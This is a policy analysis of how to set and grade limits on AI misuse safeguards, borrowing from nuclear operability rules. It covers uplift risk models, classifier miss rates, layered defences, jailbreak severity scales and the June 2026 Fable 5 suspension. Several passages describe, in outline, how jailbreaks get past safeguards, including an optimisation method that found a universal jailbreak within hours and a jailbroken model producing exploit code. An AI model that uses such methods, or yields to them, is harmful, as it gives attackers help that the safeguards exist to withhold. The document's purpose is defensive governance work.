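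The share of time during which a dangerous jailbreak is publicly available is easier to measure. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available at most 10 to 20% of the time, or 37 to 73 days a year. This measure resembles exposure time, and Anthropic regarded a classifier outage that let harmful answers through as somewhat similar to a public jailbreak, but worse. However, the measure covers only jailbreaks that someone notices and leaves out how many people would use them.

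The NRC also could not relate every finding to core damage or containment failure, so it used "other rationale" to assign significance to the rest. In one of its current methods for findings that are hard to quantify, staff weigh the effects on safety margins and on defence in depth (the use of several independent protections). The NRC considered its original mix of calculation and expert judgement an acceptable starting point and expected to improve it with experience. An AI regulator could start the same way, as long as it made clear which parts were judgements.

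### The uplift model step by step

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make the most complete attempt to connect a safeguard test to a yearly risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They call the risk added by an AI assistant its uplift.

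The model can be followed with invented numbers and straight lines in place of realistic curves.

Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt without the assistant. Half give up after one month, 30% after three months and 20% after six, so the average attempt lasts 2.6 months. Clymer and colleagues call this spread of times the willingness to pay. They call the chance of success after a given amount of time the time-cost curve. If each month of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, the expected number of successes is 10 × 2.6 × 0.0001 = 0.0026 a year, or 2.6 per 1,000 years.

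**Risk with an unprotected assistant.** People make faster progress with an assistant that answers everything. If each month now adds 0.1%, the expected number rises to 26 per 1,000 years.

**Risk with safeguards.** Safeguards slow the attacker down. If getting a month's worth of harmful requests past them takes four extra months of work, the attacker needs five months to make the progress an unrestricted user makes in one. Each month then adds only 0.02%, and the expected number falls to 5.2 per 1,000 years.

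**Uplift.** The assistant with its safeguards adds 5.2 − 2.6, or 2.6 successful attacks per 1,000 years.

In general form, the risk in each situation is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of time that people spend. The example counts successes and leaves out D. (The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant contains the curve for an unprotected one. This looks like a misprint, since it doesn't fit the definitions.) The safeguards enter through

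p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where r is the number of requests answered, Q is how many requests an unrestricted user makes per unit of time, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. In words, the attacker has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later.

A measured fall in protection shortens E(r), which brings the attacker's progress forward again:

| Extra time to get a month's requests answered | Added successes per 1,000 years |
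|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.6 |
| 2 months | 6.1 |
| 1 month | 10.4 |
| None | 23.4 |

To derive a limit, the developer starts from the tolerable uplift and finds the corresponding attacker time in the table. If the tolerable uplift is 10 per 1,000 years, the safeguards must make the attacker spend at least 1.06 months on each month's worth of requests.

When safeguards are so strong that they add more than nine months, the formula gives a lower risk with the assistant than without it, because it assumes that people keep struggling with the assistant even when they would do better on their own. A cautious developer would count the uplift as zero from that point.

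Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if somebody releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards suddenly stop working. Because attempts at misuse take time, the risk rose gradually, and in their example it took three months to pass the tolerable level. The developer would not have that warning if a harm needed only a few requests. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases for future work.

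### Which inputs anyone has measured

Only one of the model's seven inputs comes from measuring the safeguards.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| Damage per successful attack | Expert estimate |
| Time that people are willing to spend | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success without an assistant | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert estimate, informed by capability tests |
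| Rate of harmful requests | Expert estimate, informed by capability tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team measurement, adjusted and extrapolated |

To measure evasion time, a developer pays red-teamers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many they obtain over time. When the developer would normally ban an account, it instead tells the red-teamers and adds the time they would need to get a new one, which a second team measures. The measurement still depends partly on expert judgement, because experts choose the requests and allow for illegal methods that the red team can't try.

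The limit depends heavily on these guesses. In the example, ten attempts a year gave a limit of about one month of evasion time. With 20 attempts a year, the limit rises to about two and a half months. With five, it falls to less than five days. With one, the assistant would meet the target without safeguards. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of two about how many people will try to build a weapon next year, so two careful teams could reach very different limits from the same red-team results.

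Measurements of evasion time exist, but they don't fit the model neatly. Anthropic held a public challenge in which people tried to get past an early set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

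Fifty hours is little more than a working week. If an attacker spends that time once and then uses the jailbreak for months, the model's estimate of risk barely changes. The time matters much more if the jailbreak soon stops working and the attacker has to find another. In this model, fast patching may therefore improve safety as much as high initial recall. The four were skilled, so novices might take far longer. But the classifiers that Anthropic later deployed were smaller and aimed for fewer false positives, and the company warned that they might be less robust.

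Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the number of attempts is fixed. If a jailbreak were widely shared, people who would otherwise never have tried might make an attempt, and the model would then underestimate the effect of a fall in protection. The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long the work takes, and that attempts are independent.

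They call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is still better than no model. That seems right for comparing two versions of a safeguard under the same assumptions, or for finding which guess most needs better evidence. The model is less convincing as the source of a precise legal limit.

### Why the limit belongs on the miss rate

Developers usually report recall, the share of harmful requests a classifier catches, but harm comes from the requests it misses. A fall in recall from 99% to 95% multiplies misses by five, from 1 in 100 harmful requests to 5 in 100. A fall from 79% to 75% is also four points, but it raises misses by only about a fifth, from 21 to 25 in 100.

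The miss rate is also more directly related to evasion time. Suppose an attacker's tries each take the same time and succeed independently of one another. If the miss rate rises from 1% to 5%, the average number of tries needed for each answer falls from 100 to 20, which cuts the evasion time by four fifths.

If a miss rate of 1% corresponds to the four months in the example, a miss rate of 5% corresponds to 0.8 months. The uplift then rises about 4.6-fold, from 2.6 to 11.8 successes per 1,000 years. It reaches the tolerable level of 10 at a miss rate of roughly 3.8%, or recall of 96.2%. Attackers can reuse a jailbreak that works, so this conversion is only a rough guide to ordinary performance.

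A limit stated as a multiple of the launch miss rate, such as "no more than twice", treats changes at high and low recall more sensibly than a limit in percentage points. But multiples can also mislead, since a fivefold rise from 0.01% to 0.05% may add very little harm. The regime needs a fixed maximum miss rate alongside any multiple.

### Safeguards in layers

Most developers use several safeguards, so the miss rate that matters is the share of harmful requests that get past all of them. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and refusal training fails on 10%. Both figures are easy to obtain, and multiplying them gives a combined miss rate of 0.1%, but only if the failures are independent.

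The failures are unlikely to be independent. A prompt that disguises a weapons question as a chemistry exercise may get past both the classifier and the model's refusal training for the same reason. If half of the requests that get past the classifier also get past the refusal training, the combined miss rate is 1% × 50%, or 0.5%, five times the rate if the failures were independent. If all of them do, the rate is 1% and refusal training adds no protection.

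The correct formula is

combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂|₁

where m₁ is the classifier's miss rate and m₂|₁ is the refusal training's miss rate on the requests that the classifier missed. The refusal training's average over all harmful requests does not tell the developer what m₂|₁ is.

Attackers can therefore raise the combined rate from 0.1% to 0.5% by favouring prompts that get past both layers, while each layer's own rate stays the same. Separate limits for each layer would not detect the increase.

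The developer can measure the dependence by sending requests that the classifier missed straight to the model. At a 1% miss rate, a test of 10,000 requests yields about 100 misses. If the model answers 50 of them, the combined miss rate is about 0.5%, with a wide margin of error. Nuclear analysts call a similar problem common-cause failure, as when one fault disables two generators meant to back each other up.

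In 2025 Anthropic described a defence in depth that includes classifiers, refusal training, usage monitoring, a bug bounty and a search of black markets for jailbreaks. It published no figure for how often an attack that beats one layer also beats the next, so an outsider can't tell how much each layer adds.

### Limits in company frameworks

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an overview by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Numerical limits on safeguards are rare in these policies, and the clearest example has since disappeared.

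In December 2025, xAI (2025) required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test. It also required them to answer dishonestly less than 1 in 2 times on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI (2026) dropped both limits in a new framework, effective June 30, 2026, which refers instead to "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security but gives no numbers. The company says its internal tools raise an alert when a threshold is breached, so it may still use limits that it doesn't publish.

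That limit had its own weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised xAI for not specifying how a breach of its thresholds would lead to mitigation. A pump limit would be of little use to a plant operator if breaching it required no action. The same review credited Meta with the only outcome-based thresholds, but judged its trigger for mitigation too high.

Whether a model meets the limit also depends on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model violated its refusal policy in 0% to 2% of harmful chat requests, even when users tried to jailbreak it. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for AI agents, the rate was 30%. The model would meet a 5% limit on the chat requests but far exceed it on AgentHarm. xAI had not tied its limit to either test.

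Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits are qualitative. Besides its baseline, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't discuss what level of assurance would be enough.

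OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version, so that may soon change.

Qualitative wording such as "sufficiently minimize" lets a developer consider evidence that a single figure would leave out. That may be reasonable for a launch decision, which involves many people and weeks of preparation. It works less well for a safeguard already in service, because staff can't tell from the wording whether they have to act when the miss rate doubles over a weekend.

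### An illustrative scale with three levels

A workable scale could combine all three ways of choosing the number. "Normal" would end when the safeguard's performance clearly changes from its baseline at launch, since such a change deserves attention even if the harm is still tolerable. "Seriously degraded" would begin when the harm exceeds the tolerable level. A peer floor would prevent a developer from setting that upper limit weaker than what comparable developers achieve.

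The table applies this to the invented example, which has a combined miss rate of 1% at launch. The cut-offs and risk figures are illustrative, and no regulator or developer has adopted them.

| Level | Combined miss rate on a named test | Added successes per 1,000 years in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Up to 1.5% | Up to 4.5 | Launch performance, with some room for chance |
| Degraded | Above 1.5%, up to 3.5% | 4.5 to 9.5 | Clearly worse than launch, but within tolerable harm |
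| Seriously degraded | Above 3.5% | More than 9.5 | At or near the tolerable maximum of 10, or beyond it |

Like the NRC's reporting rule, the scale grades the protection as a whole, so a single classifier could be inoperable while the system is only degraded.

Deriving the limit from risk also gives an answer for the classifier whose recall fell from 97% to 94%. For the same drop in recall, the system's status depends on how often refusal training fails on the requests that the classifier misses. If it fails on a quarter of them, the combined miss rate rises from 0.75% to 1.5%, which is just within the normal range. If it fails on half, the rate rises from 1.5% to 3%, and the system is degraded. If it fails on two thirds, the rate reaches 4%, and the system is seriously degraded.

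The upper cut-off depends heavily on the guess of ten attempts a year. If experts changed it to 20, the tolerable miss rate would fall from about 3.8% to 1.7%, and a system at 2% would be classed as seriously degraded although its performance had not changed. A developer should therefore publish the assumptions beside the cut-off and revise them only on fixed dates, so that nobody can adjust the estimated number of attempts in response to a failed test.

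## Rating a single discovered jailbreak

A safeguard can stay within its miss-rate limit after someone has found a reliable way around it. Suppose a system with a combined miss rate of 1% receives 10,000 harmful requests a month and lets 100 through. One group then finds a jailbreak and uses it to send 50 more requests, all of which succeed. The system now misses 150 of 10,050, or 1.49%. That is still normal under the illustrative cut-off of 1.5%, although the group may have obtained everything it wanted.

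Real test figures would probably change even less, because a new jailbreak isn't in the test set. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as related but separate properties, which is a good reason to measure both. But testing under attack only partly solves the problem, because the score is still an average over methods the testers already know.

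The harm from one bypass depends on how often an attacker can reuse it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a universal jailbreak to a "reusable key" and reports that attacks assembled by an expert were far more likely than random ones to work in three or more of the five risk domains. A jailbreak reported in one domain may therefore also weaken safeguards in others.

Harm also depends on how capable the model remains once jailbroken. Contorted prompts can make its answers worse, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures this tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five biology benchmarks. The tax was smaller for more capable models, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Performance on reasoning-heavy tasks still tended to fall,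 and the benchmarks used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Even so, a developer can't safely assume that a jailbroken model will give poor help.

Attackers can also search for a strong bypass systematically. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. A plain refusal doesn't show an attacker how close an attempt came, so the method adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, then scores the attack by the share that do. The attacker adjusts the attack text to raise the score and gradually removes the distortions until the prompts get through without them. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

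A threshold regime therefore needs a second way to find a safeguard degraded, one that a single jailbreak can trigger regardless of test scores. Nuclear plants already have two ways: a pump can fail its surveillance test, or a manufacturer's letter about a defective part can prompt an operability determination between tests. For AI, the hard part is deciding which jailbreaks should count, because people find minor ones all the time.

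### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and they had no agreed scale to settle it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then reported that they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. A briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the order as an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both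 models for everyone.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The public had been without the model for about two and a half weeks.

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor because weaker models, such as Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. At least eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

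The comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked, because it covers only the examples Amazon's researchers happened to produce.

US officials explained much less. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June gave no basis for the restrictions. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, and his department declined to comment. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that the government had pointed to a jailbreak found by a "trusted partner". CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. According to Gold, the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos.

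*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports another explanation from a senior administration official, who blamed the company's reaction to the concerns. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* quotes a letter in which he said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. In these statements, no official graded the jailbreak or explained how serious one has to be before the government restricts a model.

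On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS described the jailbreak's severity as contested. Unlike Anthropic's account, CNAS's mentions researchers at several other companies as well as Amazon, and says the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. If that is right, the government was reacting partly to the company's conduct, and a severity scale alone might not have prevented the suspension.

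Even knowing whether a jailbreak was universal would not have helped much in rating it. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, says the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to multi-turn agent work within days. Both statements can be true, since a jailbreak may work on long tasks without working on most harmful requests. An official deciding whether the model should stay online would want to know how wide a range of harmful requests that jailbreak worked on.

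### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. It describes the draft as a welcome sign that AI developers now see the need for a similar system.

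The scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do as well, or the user needs expertise to pick out the outputs that work | Output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
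| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

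Capability gain concerns expertise in computer security, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak could therefore give a security expert valuable help but be very hard to reproduce.

The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic allows the assessor to raise that level but not to lower it. An output that is dangerous enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, can justify a higher level by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. So can a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings.

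Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a common piece of logging software. Two of its hypothetical examples are set that month, and in both a jailbroken model finds the flaw when Anthropic assumes no other tool could. The jailbreak gives attackers a capability they didn't have, so it rates as more severe. In a third example, a jailbroken present-day model does the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the level falls to CJS-0.

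Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did would also put the Amazon jailbreak at CJS-0. The government described the jailbreak as unlocking Mythos-level capabilities, which would put its capability gain at or near the top. The scale wouldn't have ended that disagreement, but the two sides could have used it to identify the fact in dispute and then tested it together.

### The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework

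In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. The assessor gives each of four components a score from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each range:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attack capabilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
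| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | The search needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

The first two components measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The assessor combines them into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how low or high the rating can be.

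Without that control, simple addition would sometimes rate a minor jailbreak above a serious one. A jailbreak that fully unlocks a dangerous model for many kinds of attack, but is very hard to find and use, would score 3 + 3 + 0 + 0, or 6. A well-known trick that gives novices slightly better help with one task would score 1 + 0 + 3 + 3, or 7. A floor can keep the first jailbreak from being rated too low because it is hard to find and use, and a ceiling can limit the second one's rating however easy it is.

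A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful. The Forum expects developers to handle such cases through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. For example, a jailbroken model might help someone overwhelm a website with traffic, but attackers can already buy that service on the black market. The rating rises only if the model provides a better attack than they could buy.

The framework is not ready to serve as a rule. The Forum set a comment period that runs until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advised against relying on the system in the meantime. Kumari's Business Standard article *Explained* also describes version 1.0 as an initial release that the Forum will test against different jailbreaks.

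### From a rated finding to a safeguard's status

Both scales rate a single jailbreak, but an operability decision concerns the safeguard as a whole. A developer could have ten open jailbreaks, each rated medium, that together help an attacker with every stage of an intrusion. Anthropic's rule on combined findings lets an assessor account for this but doesn't require it. Neither scale determines when a safeguard is sound again after the developer patches one technique.

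A regime could meet that objection fairly easily by basing the safeguard's status on its worst open finding and requiring a separate assessment of all open findings together. It could also keep a finding open until the developer has tested variants of the technique. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack and its variants and test them on models from across the industry.

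A harder problem is that the scales combine the damage a jailbreak could do with the chance that someone will use it. Under nuclear rules, a plant can't call a pump operable just because an accident is unlikely, although that likelihood may affect how soon the plant has to act. By that reasoning, capability gain and breadth should largely determine whether a safeguard is degraded, and the other two axes should mainly affect how soon it must be repaired.

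Discoverability shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a trusted researcher finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it confidential, so it scores zero for discoverability. If someone then leaks it, it gets the full score. The leak increases the danger, but the classifier was just as easy to bypass before it.

However, if regulators ignored discoverability altogether, they might have to call every safeguard degraded, because a sufficiently skilled team can probably break any of them. The discoverability axis combines how much work it takes to find a jailbreak with how many people already know the technique, and a regime could separate the two. The work required is some evidence of the safeguard's strength, so the stated safety function could specify how much expert effort the safeguard must withstand. The number of people who know the technique affects only how urgent the problem is.

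The consequences also depend on where the model runs. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, not by the technique alone. A jailbreak might make a chatbot produce dangerous text, while the same jailbreak could let an agent act on the company systems it has access to. One of the four axes CNAS proposes, "depth", covers whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended agent work. Neither industry scale has a separate axis for this, so a developer would have to assess the chatbot and the agent separately.

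### Who assigns the scores

Developers have a reason to give jailbreaks low severity ratings, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers now grade reports themselves, often with unpublished criteria that differ between companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. He and Barton-Cooper say that even with those contacts, developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to fix them.

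Some jailbreak reports may get no grade. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's rule against lowering the computed level is useful but limited. An assessor who adds up the scores and reaches "high" can't then switch to "medium" because it feels fairer, but can still choose low scores in the first place. A zero for capability gain is enough to end the assessment at CJS-0, and that score depends on which rival tools the developer chooses for comparison.

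It makes sense for developers to make the first assessment, because they have the logs, can run the model without its safeguards, and may need to act before an outsider has reproduced the attack. Outsiders can be biased too, since a researcher who wants a bounty or publicity has a reason to call a finding critical. Nuclear operators also decide whether their own equipment is operable, but inspectors check a sample of those decisions and can challenge their technical basis.

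Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose that developers publish criteria detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and that researchers be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the override in its published statistics. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would grade all submissions against one standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale as a start and want other developers to join the work.

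For an operability regime, the appeal process is probably the most urgent part, because a clearinghouse could take years to build. The developer could record its four scores and the evidence for each within a day, and an outside expert could then review any finding that either the developer or the researcher rated high. If only the developer's rating could trigger a review, the developer would still have an incentive to understate the severity.

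### The moving baseline

Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment. An unfixed jailbreak's rating can therefore drop from critical to zero when another company releases a model that gives the same help.

Anthropic defends this approach on the grounds that security work is dual use. If many models can already find a vulnerability, another model that can find it gives attackers little, but it still helps defenders find and fix the flaw. A fixed baseline would make developers spend time blocking searches for Log4Shell years after everyone could run them, and would distract developers from new jailbreaks that do give attackers something extra.

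The argument is convincing for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but less so for deciding whether a safeguard works, because a broken safeguard could become operable without any repair. Developers could also use one another's failures as an excuse. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and someone finds a universal jailbreak for each. If the baseline includes jailbroken models, each company can cite the other's model and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers would have had no such help if both safeguards had held. This concern applies to the Forum's framework, since the alternatives that Tom's Hardware describes include black-market services and language models with fewer safeguards.

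Some scoring systems don't compare a jailbreak with other tools at all. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses the formula

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models affected, R the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique, and F the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. The score would stay the same if a new rival tool appeared.

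But this formula gives a higher score to jailbreaks that work on many companies' models. A jailbreak that affected only one vendor's model, but worked on every subject with perfect fidelity, would score 6.65, slightly less than 0DIN's example. If that model were the most dangerous on the market, the score would badly understate the problem. A fixed formula avoids the moving baseline only because it leaves out how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities.

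A better compromise is to fix the baseline for a set period. When the developer puts a safeguard into service, it would list the tools and models that count toward the baseline, leaving out jailbroken versions of other models. It would use that list for operability decisions and could still use an up-to-date list to set repair priorities. At fixed review dates, perhaps every six months, it could remove a capability from the safeguard's stated function if others now offered it openly. An old jailbreak could then drop out of scope only through a recorded decision that outsiders could question.

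The industry has not settled the matter either. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called its "baselining challenge" an open question more than a year before the rating framework appeared.

### Which rating could mean seriously degraded

Neither scale has a level called "seriously degraded". The table below shows where such a level might begin if the assessor used a baseline fixed at launch. The correspondences are illustrative, and neither Anthropic nor the Forum has proposed them.

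| What the jailbreak provides | Status of the safeguard | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing dangerous beyond what existing tools offer | Operable, with a defect to repair | CJS-0, or a Forum capability gain of 0 |
| Some dangerous help with a limited set of tasks | Degraded | CJS-1 or CJS-2, or a capability gain of 1 or 2 |
| Expert-level help across many tasks, or one output that could cause severe harm by itself | Seriously degraded | CJS-3 or CJS-4, or a capability gain of 3 with a scope of at least 2 |

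A safeguard should count as seriously degraded once a jailbreak is rated "high", mainly because waiting for "critical" would be too late. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. The lower threshold would cause more false alarms, however, and each one could restrict a model that many people rely on.

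The total score shouldn't be the only trigger. A universal jailbreak known to one confidential researcher could fall below CJS-3 because it scores zero for discoverability. The description in the first column should therefore take precedence over the rating when the two conflict. A narrow jailbreak would normally make the safeguard degraded, unless its one output was dangerous enough to reach the top category alone. This fills a gap in the earlier definition of the safeguard's function.

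Under these rules, Fable 5's safeguard in June would have been operable with a defect if Anthropic's account was right, and seriously degraded if the technique gave users Mythos-level help. To find out which, CAISI could have tried the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 could do but weaker models could not. Success on a range of those tasks would have put the safeguard in the bottom row, even if Haiku could find every vulnerability in Amazon's original report.

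## How long a degraded safeguard may stay in service

A developer that declares a safeguard degraded has to decide how long the model may keep running while staff repair the safeguard. Without a repair period, every serious jailbreak would take the model offline at once, but the period needs a deadline or the declaration would have no consequences. US nuclear plants set the time either as a fixed period or by a risk calculation, which is simple enough to try on an AI safeguard.

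### Fixed and calculated times at nuclear plants

Most allowed outage times are fixed periods, such as the 72 hours for a diesel generator. According to the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving changes to plant licences, these periods come from operating experience, risk insights and engineering judgement. They can change when the analysis improves. For one family of pressurised water reactors, the NRC prepared a model licence change that lets one containment spray train be out of service for up to seven days, provided the plant has an up-to-date risk model.

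A fixed period takes little account of what else is out of service. In 2007, NRC staff accepted an industry method that lets a plant calculate a longer time from its actual condition, called a risk-informed completion time:

allowed time = risk budget ÷ added risk per unit of time

Each outage may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage and at most 1 in 1,000,000 to the probability of a large early release of radioactive material. No outage may last longer than 30 days.

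Suppose a failed pump adds core damage risk at a rate of 5 in 10,000 per year. Dividing 1 in 100,000 by that rate gives 0.02 years, or 7.3 days. If the pump adds only 1 in 10,000 per year, the formula gives 36.5 days, but the plant has to stop at 30. The original fixed time stays in the licence, so the calculation can only lengthen the allowed time.

Under the NRC template, staff must act to reduce the risk once they expect an outage to use more than a tenth of the budget. In the 7.3-day example, that threshold is about 17.5 hours. If more equipment fails, they have at most 12 hours to recalculate. They must also find out whether a failed item's twin has the same defect. If they don't know by the end of the fixed time, they must either include the higher chance of a shared failure in the calculation or take extra steps to protect the equipment that still works.

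A plant may not use a calculated time once a system has lost its safety function, for example because both of its pumps are out.

The method takes a lot of preparation. The NRC's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee* (2007) describe the pilot plant, the South Texas Project, which had a database of precalculated times for about 20,000 maintenance states. An engineer was on duty or on call at all hours for states the database didn't cover. NRC staff considered dropping the fixed times altogether but kept them, partly because the plant would immediately need another basis for its decision if someone discovered a fault in the calculating tool.

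The results also depend on the risk model. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that plant risk assessments assume plants always follow the safety rules and have no design problems, although violations and design problems occur every year. If the model underestimates the added risk, the allowed time will be too long. Operators still want to use the method, as in Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026) for its two reactors at Limerick in Pennsylvania.

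### A risk budget for an AI safeguard

For an AI safeguard, the added risk could be the number of extra harmful requests that get an answer each day. If N is the number of harmful attempts a day, m₀ the normal combined miss rate, m the current one and B the budget, then

allowed time = B ÷ (N × (m − m₀))

In this invented example, a model receives 200 harmful requests a day, and its safeguard normally misses 1% of them. The developer has decided that one episode of degradation may let through at most 24 extra harmful requests, as many as get through in 12 normal days.

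| Combined miss rate | Extra requests answered per day | Allowed time | A tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.2 | 120 days | 12 days |
| 5% | 8 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 20% | 38 | 15 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 100% | 198 | 2.9 hours | 17 minutes |

The first row shows why a maximum is useful. Almost nothing extra gets through at 1.1%, but a developer given 120 days to fix a known fault might never fix it. The last column shows when compensatory measures would be due under the nuclear one-tenth rule.

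The developer would also need a yearly limit, since a budget for each episode doesn't limit the number of episodes. Ten episodes a year that each let through 24 requests would add 240 to the 730 that get through anyway. Similarly, the nuclear method requires plants to periodically add up the risk from all their extensions.

The formula treats all harmful requests as equal, even though 24 answers to one competent person could cover most of a plan and the same number given to curious teenagers may do no damage. A developer could weight requests by severity or keep a separate, smaller budget for each domain.

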